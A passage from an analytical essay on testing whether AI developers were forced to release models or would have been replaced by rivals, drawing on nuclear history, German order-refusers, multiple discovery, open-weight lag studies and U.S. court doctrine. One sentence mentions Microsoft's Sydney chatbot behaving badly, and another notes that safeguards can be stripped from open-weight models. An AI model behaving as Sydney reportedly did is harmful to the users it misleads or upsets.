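| March 1948: the spy Klaus Fuchs hands over details of American hydrogen bomb research | June 1948: the government orders research on a hydrogen bomb |
| 31 January 1950: Truman orders work on the Super to continue | Within four days a top-level committee discusses the Soviet bomb; on 26 February the government orders one by 1954 |
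| 1 November 1952: first large American hydrogen explosion | 2 December 1952: Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the programme, demands every effort |
| 1 March 1954: a more powerful American test | March and April 1954: Soviet scientists discover the principle of an efficient large bomb |

A conference at the Soviet weapons laboratory had recommended how to organise the work in June 1949, but Beria made no new administrative decisions until the day of Truman's announcement. That would be a striking coincidence if the Soviet programme had been running to its own timetable. But the timing doesn't prove that the announcement prompted his decisions, because the programme might have expanded then for other reasons. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only five months earlier, and in December the laboratory had already ordered the recruitment of more theorists.

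Nothing in Goncharov's account suggests that the Soviet Union would have given up the hydrogen bomb for good if the United States had held back. In July 1950 the laboratory's scientific council considered a powerful atomic bomb as a substitute and rejected the idea, partly because hydrogen bombs offered almost unlimited explosive power, a reason that had nothing to do with the United States. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or as stupidity. He worked on the programme but did not make policy, and Washington never tested his opinion by offering to hold back.

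Waiting might still have been acceptable. The physicist Herbert York concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, long before the Soviet archives opened, that the advisers had been basically right. Goncharov's dates partly support him. The Soviet device of August 1953 exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, and the United States had successfully tested an atomic bomb of similar force in 1952. The Soviets did not test a bomb of the more efficient type until November 1955. Their scientists had renewed their search for it after the American test of March 1954 convinced them that a workable design existed. If the United States had held back, they would have lacked that proof and the same reason to hurry. The evidence suggests that a Soviet hydrogen bomb was coming in any case, though perhaps later, and that the United States could have waited at least a few years without disaster.

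Other historians can't fully check this account. Goncharov relied on the Russian Presidential Archive, which was closed to foreign scholars, and he headed a department at the laboratory whose history he was writing. Holloway describes a bitter Russian dispute over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit for the Soviet bomb, so a weapons scientist had some reason to stress original work. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russia has since declassified extensive material on the years up to the mid-1950s. Even complete files would record how Soviet leaders reacted to what the United States did, and might contain nothing about how they would have reacted to a renunciation.

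### What happened to people who refused

Records can show that an actor saw another option. An investigator can then look at what happened to people who took that option to find out whether it was bearable. Historians have done this with Germans who refused orders to murder civilians and prisoners during the Second World War. The comparison with AI developers is only about method and does not liken releasing a product to taking part in mass murder.

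German soldiers and police commonly believed that anyone who refused such an order risked death or a concentration camp, and many people still believed this long after the war. Many defendants in postwar courts, including industrialists, used versions of this claim as a defence. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, checked the claim against the files of West German war crimes investigators. He found 85 cases in which at least one person had refused, with the following consequences. Some cases appear in more than one row.

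| Consequence of refusing | Cases |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Reprimand, or a threat that superiors did not carry out | 15 |
| Transfer to another unit or back to Germany | 14 |
| Demotion or no further promotion | 7 |
| House arrest or an investigation, later dropped | 5 |
| Having to help in another way, such as guarding the site | 4 |
| Posting to a combat unit as punishment | 3 |
| Resignation or removal from the post | 3 |
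| Break-up of the refuser's unit | 2 |
| Concentration camp | 1 |

Kitterman found no proof that anyone had died for refusing, though one of the three men posted to combat units died in action. His results agree with Herbert Jäger's earlier German study, from 1967, which covers many of the same cases. In 54 of Jäger's 103 cases the refusal had no bad consequences, and in 35 they were fairly mild, such as a transfer or a reprimand. In the other 14, witnesses at first reported a danger to life or limb, but some reports proved false and others had a different explanation. By 1995 Kitterman had 135 cases and had still found no death for refusing, according to the Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*.

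The claim that refusing meant death has to pass a hoop test: some of the people who refused should have died for it. If the 135 cases were a random sample and only one refuser in 45 had died for refusing, the chance of finding no deaths among them would have been about 5 percent. The sample is not random, and an officer who shot a man on the spot might have left no witness willing to testify. But defendants had every reason to search for such a case, since it would have supported their defence.

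The case of Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig, the man who went to a concentration camp, complicates Kitterman's conclusion. In November 1941 Hornig received an order to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He refused and told his men that the shooting was a crime. An SS and police court convicted him of undermining their fighting spirit, and he was in Buchenwald until the end of the war, though he kept his rank and pay. Kitterman argues that Hornig suffered for teaching his men that they could lawfully disobey, not for refusing himself. The charges support this reading, but Hornig had also refused the order, so it is safer to conclude that the manner of refusing affected the risk. A police major at Sumy in Ukraine demanded to see a court's sentence against the people he was to execute, with a judge and a prosecutor present, and nobody punished him.

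Refusers also differed from those who obeyed. Officers made up 57 of Kitterman's 85 cases, and he thinks their knowledge of military law and the chain of command helped them. Some refusers had also prepared. Walter Entrich, a police commander in Ukraine, could expect support because he and his superior had agreed that they would both reject such orders. If people mostly refused where it was fairly safe, their experience understates the danger to everyone else. The other 28 cases involved enlisted men, so refusal was possible without an officer's rank, but these cases don't show that it was equally safe for every private.

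The best way to check a claim of compulsion is to compare people in nearly the same position. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes an army battalion whose commander, in early October 1941, ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. One obeyed at once. The second reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry out the shooting and withdrew to his office. All three received the same order from the same superior at the same time, so the order alone can't explain why the first man obeyed immediately.

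None of this research shows what the men who obeyed believed, and any who sincerely expected to die for refusing were in Hilda's position.

A good comparison for laboratory A would be a developer that held its model back even though it had similar savings and a rival close to launching. If that developer lost some customers but stayed in business, A could probably have waited too. A developer with a wealthy parent company would be a poor match. Several AI developers have delayed releases, but a delay counts against A's claim only if the developer was in a similar position. The comparison should also include companies that waited and failed, though they are harder to find because their records may not have survived.

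A case in which someone refused to act can refute a claim of compulsion without refuting the claim that someone else would have acted instead. In 1941 an officer of the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, asked the police major Bernhard Griese for men to help shoot Jews near Georgenburg. Griese forbade his battalion to take part and travelled to Königsberg, where he obtained a written order that protected his refusal. The SS and police investigated him but dropped the matter, and he soon received a high military decoration. While he was away, the SD shot the 365 victims itself.

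## Estimating whether and when someone else would have acted

The SD could replace Griese's battalion because it had its own men and intended to carry out the shooting. Other replacements would have needed more time or would have done something slightly different. An investigator can therefore learn more by asking how much later and in what way someone else would have acted than by asking only whether anyone would have.

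### Measuring the delay

The delay is the counterfactual date minus the actual date. If laboratory A released its model on 15 March, and laboratory B would have released a comparable one on 15 April if A had waited, the delay is 31 days. If nobody else would ever have released one, the delay is infinite and the replacement claim is false for any time window.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a comparable act. If developer A had not released its model, developer B might have offered the public some kind of chatbot in April, one as capable as A's in July, and one that anyone could download the following year. Describing A's act vaguely can make the delay seem shorter, so the description should include whatever people object to. If critics complain that A let anyone download its model, the delay runs until someone else would have released a downloadable model of similar ability.

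Usually nobody can name the exact date when someone else would have acted, so an investigator has to work with probabilities. Suppose A has three rivals, each with a 10 percent chance of releasing a comparable model in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that none does so in a given month is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent. The chance that none does so for six months is 0.729 to the sixth power, or about 15 percent, so the chance that at least one does is about 85 percent. The average wait for the first release is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.729), or about 4 months.

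If the three rivals were hurrying partly because of A, A's director can't use the 85 percent to show that waiting would have achieved little. That figure assumes each rival had a 10 percent monthly chance of release, and using it breaks the rule of cotenability because the argument supposes that A held back. If A's restraint would have cut each rival's monthly chance to 3 percent, the chance of a release within six months falls to 42 percent, and the average wait is about 11 months.

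Whether the rivals' release dates are independent matters just as much. Suppose all three rivals are waiting for the same new chip. The supplier has a 10 percent chance of delivering it each month, and all three release as soon as it arrives. Each rival still has a 10 percent chance of releasing each month, but the chance that at least one of them releases is also only 10 percent.

| Assumption | Someone releases within six months | Someone releases within a year | Average wait |
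|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent rivals, 10% a month each | 85% | 98% | about 4 months |
| Three independent rivals, 3% a month each | 42% | 67% | about 11 months |
| Three rivals waiting for one chip, 10% a month | 47% | 72% | 10 months |

Real rivals are only partly independent, because they read the same papers, hire one another's staff and buy from the same suppliers. Asking what could have stopped all of them at once is therefore more useful than counting them. The constant monthly chance is also a simplification, because a rival with a launch booked for April is very likely to release then and very unlikely to release earlier.

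### The probability of necessity

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a more general quantity, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both occurred. If the cause is A's March release and the outcome is that the public has a comparable model by mid-September, the probability of necessity is the chance that no rival would have released one by then. That chance is 15 percent on the first line of the table and 58 percent on the second. It depends on the deadline, falling to 2 percent and 33 percent if the deadline is the following March.

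Harms need more data, because a release doesn't always lead to harm. Imagine 200 similar situations. In 100 of them the leading laboratory released its model, and a wave of fraud followed in 80. In the other 100 it held back, and fraud followed anyway in 60. If releasing a model never prevents fraud, then about 60 of the 80 waves would have happened without the release, and the probability of necessity is

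(0.80 − 0.60) ÷ 0.80 = 25 percent.

But some releases might prevent fraud, perhaps by giving banks a better tool for detecting it. In that case, we can only tell from the data that the probability of necessity is between 25 and 50 percent. The upper limit assumes that all 20 releases not followed by fraud prevented it. Then only 40 of the 80 waves that did occur would have happened anyway.

Even this range assumes that the two groups were otherwise alike, as they would tend to be if chance had decided which laboratories released. If laboratories held back mainly where fraud was already rare, the comparison exaggerates the effect of releasing. Nobody has 200 comparable AI releases, let alone randomly chosen ones, so investigators have to use weaker evidence, such as how often people have independently developed the same thing and how fast followers have caught up with leaders.

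### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought such cases suggested that inventions become more or less inevitable once a culture has the necessary knowledge.

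The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the norm. He thought many discoveries look unique only because other scientists, like the second assassin who never fired, abandoned the same work when they learned that someone had beaten them to it. Merton was surely right about some cases, but his argument makes the theory hard to refute, because a discovery with only one known author could always have had hidden rivals. A historian should want to see a rival's unfinished work before counting that rival.

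Critics question whether the people on such lists really discovered the same thing. In 1983 the economist Don Patinkin proposed counting someone as a discoverer only if the idea was the central message of their work. By this test, he denied that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had anticipated Keynes's *General Theory*. The dates can also be far apart. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and other botanists reported the same patterns only in 1900. Even if someone else was bound to make his discovery, it could have taken another 34 years.

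A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out the discoveries that only one person made. Merton had collected 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared these numbers with what chance would produce. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, two men would reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three men in 61 and four men in 15, which is close to Merton's count. But 368 apples would be taken by one man alone, and another 368 would be left untouched. So even if 58 percent of all discoveries (368 of the 632 apples taken) had only one discoverer, we could expect a list much like Merton's. A long list of multiples therefore can't establish that most discoveries had more than one discoverer, although the match doesn't prove that discovery works the way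 Price imagined.

Philosophers of science also disagree about whether science could have produced different theories that worked equally well. James Cushing argued in 1994 that David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics could have become the standard one if events in the 1920s had gone differently. Bohm's version makes the same predictions as the standard one but describes particles very differently. Skeptics can reply that nature limits which theories can succeed, so a very different physics is harder to imagine than a very different war.

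The same reply supports the claim that someone else would have found the same technique more than the claim that someone else would have made the same release. If a training method works, it works for anyone who tries it. A company's decision to offer the result free to the public is much less constrained by nature, and another company might have made that decision differently or not at all.

### The copies of GPT-2

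In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It described the model in a paper but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would publish it. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version, 27 weeks after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI released its largest version on 5 November.

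The Brown release is very strong evidence that another group would have released something comparable if OpenAI had gone on withholding the model, because it came 11 weeks before OpenAI's own release. It is much weaker evidence that someone else would have built such a model if OpenAI had never announced one, because both groups were following a published description of a model they knew worked.

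Leahy's decision shows that someone able to replace an actor may not be willing to. But it made little difference to what the public could download, because Gokaslan and Cohen published two months later. When many people can do something, one person's refusal may delay it only briefly.

### How far followers trail leaders

Researchers now measure how long trailing AI developers take to catch up with the leaders. Most of this work compares closed models, which people can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that model. The average gap between the two dates was four months, up from three in an earlier study.

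This test favors the followers. Epoch AI estimated each model's score many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. When it required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. It also warns that the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it adds that people running private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, which may make those models perform worse than they should.

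The gap also depends on the task. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compares models' hacking skills. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, matched a leading closed model from February on short tasks, but on longer simulated attacks against a computer network it matched one from the previous November. The gap was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research, includes a finding from October of a six-to-seven-month gap in cyber capabilities. The gap also depends on which model is following. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

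Lags between models also vary considerably over time, which averages don't show. Epoch AI reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

A model that matches an earlier one on tests may still be released in a different form. AISI points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. So if a company releases a closed model and says that an open-weight one would have followed within months, the release it describes is different from its own and possibly more dangerous.

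The leading closed developers are much closer to one another. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. In Epoch AI's data the three models score 155.9, 155.3 and 156.6, and the margins of error are far wider than these differences. If any one of the three companies had held its model back, the public would probably still have had a model of about the same general ability within two weeks. This is good evidence for a replacement claim about one company, provided the other two would have kept to their release dates, but it is not evidence about what would have happened if all three had waited.

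### Why a lag is not a delay

These studies measure the lag between a leader's release and a follower's matching one. A replacement claim concerns the delay until the follower would have released if the leader had not, which can be longer or shorter than the lag. Suppose A releases in March and C matches it in July, a lag of four months. If C learned from A's release that the approach worked, and would otherwise have needed until the following March to find out, the delay is 12 months. But if C was ready in April and postponed its launch because A had already won the customers, the delay is one month.

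The time other developers take to catch up with a leader is probably often shorter than the time they would have needed without one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers with little computing power could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models (distillation). Copying and distillation both need a leader. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public. Several developers likewise followed OpenAI's o1 within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because others put more effort into a feat once they know someone has managed it.

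Distillation, or training on another model's output, probably helps even more. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow from 3–6 months to about nine. It attributed this to American limits on rented chips and to leading developers' efforts to block distillation, though several Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. If leaders can lengthen the lag by guarding their models, its length depends partly on what they allow.

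Followers also do a lot of work of their own. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying were enough. Leaders borrow from followers too, especially when a follower publishes its model. So followers would probably have reached the same abilities without a leader, but after a longer delay than the measured lags, and nobody has measured how much longer.

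### Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT

One public argument includes a numerical estimate of a delay of this kind. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers those people would rate highly. OpenAI later used RLHF for ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Some people concerned about AI safety complained that such work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer.

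Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, replied that as RLHF became more useful, it became increasingly overdetermined that someone would develop it. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

A commenter disagreed that the outcome was overdetermined. OpenAI had released GPT-3 about two and a half years before ChatGPT (the commenter said a year and a half), and in that time no other leading laboratory except Anthropic had set up its own RLHF work. The commenter didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano answered that the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have built it or something equally good without him. The commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had persuaded him that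 the work would speed up AI. If the same argument could have stopped Christiano, Schulman and Anthropic, their decisions to do the work were not independent of each other.

They also disagreed about how much ChatGPT had increased investment in AI. The commenter credited it with about $10 billion extra. Christiano thought it more reasonable to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. He thought ChatGPT had caused such a stir because people hadn't realised how good language models had become, and that they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. But GPT-4 was OpenAI's own next model, so this argument doesn't show that another company would have had the same effect.

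Christiano and the commenter came closer to agreeing after the commenter explained that the $10 billion was a share of total AI investment in 2023, which the commenter estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 percent, and estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later without its release. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly into AGI research, and partly because there was a small chance that the release had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. Another participant thought the investment totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion in total.

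The discussion soon turned to a possible test, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that the commenter called it economically unviable. Another participant had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and on that basis the commenter argued that the best substitute for RLHF was much worse. Someone else replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly, since older models made without RLHF did not repeat themselves as it did. Even if the guess was right, Sydney's failures can't establish how well a more carefully trained substitute would have worked.

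Both estimates of the delay are guesses, and Christiano was judging the effects of his own work. The estimates also concern the arrival of AGI, which may never have depended much on any one product. Another company could have taken far longer than four or even 16 weeks to release a popular chatbot, and Google has given its own estimate of when it would have released one.

### Technologies that people resisted

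Christiano wrote that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while the commenter thinks events are more "contingent and random". People who share his view often assume that if a technology is valuable enough, somebody will pursue it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases that count against this assumption. In each case, someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because it would have harmed others. The project's researchers have studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, and *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three.

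Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no large country has deployed it. Opposition from scientists seems to have discouraged the research that might have made governments enthusiastic. The governments' chances of acting were therefore not independent, so someone who just counted the governments that stood to benefit would have greatly overestimated the chance that one would go ahead.

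AI Impacts chose these cases because people held back, so they can't show how often restraint succeeds. Geoengineering is also a poor match for a commercial AI model. A country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone else, while a company that releases a model keeps the revenue. Nuclear power is a closer match in this respect, and countries have differed in how much they held back from it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power.

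In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show whether a vaccine works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. Many people urged researchers to run such trials during the covid pandemic, but ethical worries delayed them. Researchers in Britain infected a small group of volunteers in 2021, when the first vaccines were already in use, so the trial came too late to speed them up.

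## How courts test such claims

A historian who can't tell whether laboratory B would have released its model by April can leave the question open, but a judge often has to rule on such questions. Courts have therefore had to settle who must prove such a claim, how strong the proof must be and which evidence counts, and they publish their reasons. After the Second World War, German industrialists on trial at Nuremberg claimed that they had been forced to act. American courts often hear claims that something would have happened anyway, especially in disputes over police searches and employee dismissals.

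### The industrialists at Nuremberg

Friedrich Flick controlled a large group of German coal, iron and steel companies. In 1947 an American military tribunal tried him and five of his leading officials. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949), prosecutors charged all six with using slave labourers and prisoners of war in the group's plants. As with the men who refused orders to kill, the comparison with AI developers concerns only the method of testing the claim.

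The defendants pleaded necessity, a defence for people who break the law because they have no other way to escape a grave danger. The tribunal accepted the plea for four of them: Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger. It found that the state's officials and secret police were always "present", ready to inflict "savage and immediate punishment" on anyone who seemed to obstruct its decrees. The judges in a later trial of managers of the chemical company I.G. Farben quoted this passage in their judgment. The Mazal Library, an online collection of Holocaust documents, reproduces that judgment.

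The tribunal rejected the plea for Flick and for Bernhard Weiss. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had himself sought a larger production quota of railway freight cars for one of the group's firms, and had helped to obtain Russian prisoners of war to build them. All six men lived under the same dictatorship, so the tribunal looked at what each had done and whether the state had required it.

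The four acquittals on this charge are open to more doubt. The passage about savage punishment describes the general climate of terror. The research on refusers suggests that such a climate is a poor guide to what would have happened to a particular person, although the refusers were soldiers and police officers rather than managers.

Flick's defence also made a replacement claim. One of the lawyers asked why the defendants should have sacrificed themselves when the workers would still have been enslaved and somebody else would have filled the orders. According to the Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VI*, the prosecutors called the question academic, because nothing in the record suggested that Flick would have preferred idle plants to slave labour even if the state had promised not to harm him. This is a good answer to a claim of compulsion, but it doesn't answer the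 replacement claim, since the workers might have been enslaved elsewhere whatever Flick preferred.

A second tribunal tried Alfried Krupp and eleven other officials of the Krupp steel and arms company in 1947–48. It convicted all but one of employing prisoners of war, foreign civilians and concentration camp inmates under inhuman conditions, and sentenced Krupp to twelve years (*United States v Krupp*, 1948). The judges treated Flick's own conviction as an exception to the necessity defence and stated the principle behind it more generally. State pressure was no defence if it had not overpowered the will of the accused and had only coincided with what they wanted.

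Grace, the bank manager who opened the safe because she disliked her employers, would fail this test too. Laboratory A would also fail it if its directors had decided on a March release before the lender's ultimatum arrived.

### Emergencies of one's own making

A person who is at fault for creating an emergency may lose the defence of necessity. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a model statute that many American states have drawn on, ties the rule to the degree of fault, so someone who recklessly caused the emergency cannot plead necessity against a charge that requires only recklessness. For example, a driver who sets out knowing that his brakes are failing, and then swerves into a parked car to avoid a pedestrian, can be guilty of recklessly damaging the car even though he had no better option when he swerved.

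A company can end up in a similar position, as Weiss's did. His firm came under pressure to find enough workers to fill its larger quota, but only because its own managers had asked for that quota. The tribunal rejected his plea because he had acted on his own initiative, so it did not need a separate rule about self-created emergencies.

Suppose laboratory A promised its investors a March release while its engineers were warning that testing would last until May. By March, breaking the promise might well have meant bankruptcy. The claim that A was forced to release would then be true of March, but an investigator would learn more by examining the promise. The case would be different if A had borrowed on ordinary terms and the lender had unexpectedly changed its demands, because the rule applies only to people who were at fault for the pressure they faced. Similarly, if a developer blames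 a race it helped to start, its degree of fault depends on how far it could have foreseen its rivals' response.

The rule determines who may use the excuse. It doesn't show that an acceptable alternative existed at the later date, so it can't prove that a claim of compulsion is false.

### A search already under way

On Christmas Eve 1968, ten-year-old Pamela Powers disappeared from a YMCA in Des Moines, Iowa. A man named Williams surrendered to the police in Davenport, about 160 miles east. The Des Moines police promised not to question him while they drove him back. On the way, a detective named Leaming told him that snow was coming, that it might hide the girl's body, and that her parents deserved a Christian burial for her. Williams eventually led the police to the body.

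In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld a ruling overturning Williams's conviction, because Leaming's speech amounted to interrogation and violated Williams's right to a lawyer. At a second trial the prosecutors left out Williams's statements but presented evidence from the body, arguing that volunteers would soon have found the body without his help. The second jury also convicted him, and the case returned to the Supreme Court.

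In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the prosecutors' argument that the police would have obtained the evidence by lawful means anyway. The prosecutors had to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not. Their proof came mainly from the search for the body. Some 200 volunteers had been moving west towards it since about 10 a.m. An agent named Ruxlow had divided maps of two counties into squares and assigned each square to a team of four to six people, who were told to check roads, ditches and culverts. He suspended the search at about 3 p.m., when Williams had begun to cooperate. By then one team was two and a half miles from the body, which lay beside a culvert just inside the next county. According to testimony, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to reach it. Because of the freezing weather, the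 body would have been in essentially the same condition.

The prosecution specified who would have found the body, how, roughly when and in what state. The search had begun before Leaming's speech. The Court said that inevitable discovery "involves no speculative elements" and depends on "demonstrated historical facts" that the other side can check or challenge.

The judges were also right to assume that the search would have continued without Leaming's speech, although it had actually stopped. It stopped because Williams offered to help, and he made that offer after the speech, so removing the speech also removes the reason for stopping. By the same logic, if B shelved its model only because A released first, an investigator asking what would have happened without A's release should suppose that B would have carried on.

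Still, the Court exaggerated when it said that nothing was speculative. Ruxlow had obtained a map of the county where the body lay but had not yet divided it into squares. The Court relied on his 1977 testimony that he would have done so and continued the search. Williams called this a rationalisation after the fact, though the two courts that heard the testimony believed it. The search would also have needed three to five more hours, taking it into a late December evening, and Leaming himself had warned that the police might not find the body after a snowfall. The Supreme Court did not weigh that warning in its opinion. The state trial judge had found that the volunteers would have resumed an interrupted search where they left off, so discovery was likely but its timing was less certain.

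The justices disagreed about how much proof to demand. William Brennan, joined by Thurgood Marshall, accepted the exception for inevitable discovery but wanted the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence". He argued that a finding about a hypothetical event differs in kind from a finding about an actual one. John Paul Stevens thought the ordinary standard was enough, because the defense could test evidence about a real search. He said the prosecution should carry the burden of proof because its own violation had made it impossible to see what the search would have found, so it should bear the risk of a mistake.

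Later courts relaxed the test. In *Inevitable Discovery* (1992), Bloom concluded that lower courts had stretched the exception beyond what the Supreme Court had envisaged. Farb, in *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, describes a North Carolina ruling that the exception does not always require a separate investigation to have been under way when the police broke the law. Without such an investigation, a court has to judge whether the police would have thought to look, and where. A replacement claim is weaker for the same reason if B had no model in preparation and A can say only that B would surely have started one.

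### The teacher's phone call

In February 1971 an Ohio school principal sent some of his teachers a memorandum about how they should dress. One of them, Doyle, phoned a local radio station about it, and the station reported the dress code. About a month later the school board decided not to renew his contract. In its letter explaining the decision, the board mentioned the phone call and an obscene gesture he had made to students in the cafeteria. Over the previous year he had also quarrelled with another teacher, who slapped him, argued with cafeteria staff over his serving of spaghetti, and sworn at students.

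The trial court ruled that the Constitution protected the phone call as free speech. Because the call had played a "substantial part" in the board's decision, the court ordered it to take Doyle back and pay his lost wages. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Under the trial court's rule, a teacher whom the board was about to drop for good reasons could save his job by making a protected phone call.

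The Supreme Court replaced the rule with a two-step test. The employee must first show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor in the decision. The employer must then show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without that conduct. Lawyers call this the same-decision defense. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the board had met the test, because the lower courts had never applied it.

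Doyle had no tenure, so the board could have dropped him for no reason at all. The Court nevertheless distinguished what the board could have done from what it would have done. People defending a decision often confuse the two. A developer may point out that its model was finished and that no law prevented a March release, but this shows only that it could have released in March even without pressure from a rival.

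The board's letter also leaves the matter unsettled, because it lists two reasons without showing whether either would have been enough alone. A complaint about Doyle's behaviour from before February 1971 that recommended letting him go would be much better evidence, as would the board's treatment of other untenured teachers with similar records who had not called a radio station. The board dropped nine others that year, but this helps its case only if their records resembled his.

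The board argued, in effect, that it would have dropped Doyle anyway, not that anyone had forced it to. A developer that proved the same about its own action would undermine its claim that it was forced to act.

### Reasons discovered afterwards

Christine McKennon had worked for a Nashville newspaper publisher for about thirty years when it dismissed her at 62. The company said it was cutting costs, and she sued for age discrimination. In testimony before the trial, she admitted copying confidential financial documents and taking them home. She said she had feared being dismissed because of her age and wanted the papers as protection. The company then wrote to her that it would have dismissed her at once if it had known.

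In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publishing Co.* (1995), a company learned after dismissing an employee that she had copied confidential documents. For the purposes of the appeal, everyone assumed that age was the only reason for her dismissal and that the company would have dismissed her for the copying anyway. Two lower courts ruled that she could therefore recover nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. It reasoned that the company "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have", so the copying could not have been the reason for the dismissal.

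The company's later discovery that McKennon had copied documents still limited what she could receive. The Court thought it pointless to give her job back if the company could lawfully dismiss her again immediately. As a starting point, it calculated lost wages from the day of the unlawful dismissal to the day the company learned about the copying. But the company first had to prove that it would have dismissed her for the copying alone, and a written rule would not necessarily prove that.

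This division is useful beyond employment law. Suppose A learns in June that B had secretly scheduled an April launch. A cannot say B's plan forced it to launch in March, because nobody at A knew of the plan then. The discovery may still support the replacement claim, and so reduce the estimate of how much earlier the public got such a model because of A.

### Using these standards outside court

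Historians can adopt several of these practices. Whoever relies on a counterfactual should have to support it, as the prosecutors did in *Nix* and the school board had to do in *Mt. Healthy*. When a developer uses one as an excuse, the burden is on the developer, which also holds most of the records. Critics have the same burden, because even if A fails to prove that B would have released, that does not prove that waiting would have prevented any harm.

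The cases also support the historian's preference for evidence from the time. Ruxlow's maps and the position of the volunteers were more informative than anything he could remember in 1977, and his later testimony helped mainly by explaining them. The Nuremberg cases show that an investigator needs a way to separate the pressure from the actor's own wishes. Anything the actor did beyond what the pressure required, like Weiss's request for a larger quota, is especially good evidence of those wishes.

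The verdicts themselves are less useful to a historian, because they depend on the standard of proof. A court would accept a claim that is 60 percent likely if the standard is a preponderance of the evidence, but would reject it under Brennan's stricter standard. A historian doesn't have to accept or reject the claim, and can instead report about a 60 percent chance that B would have released by the end of April.

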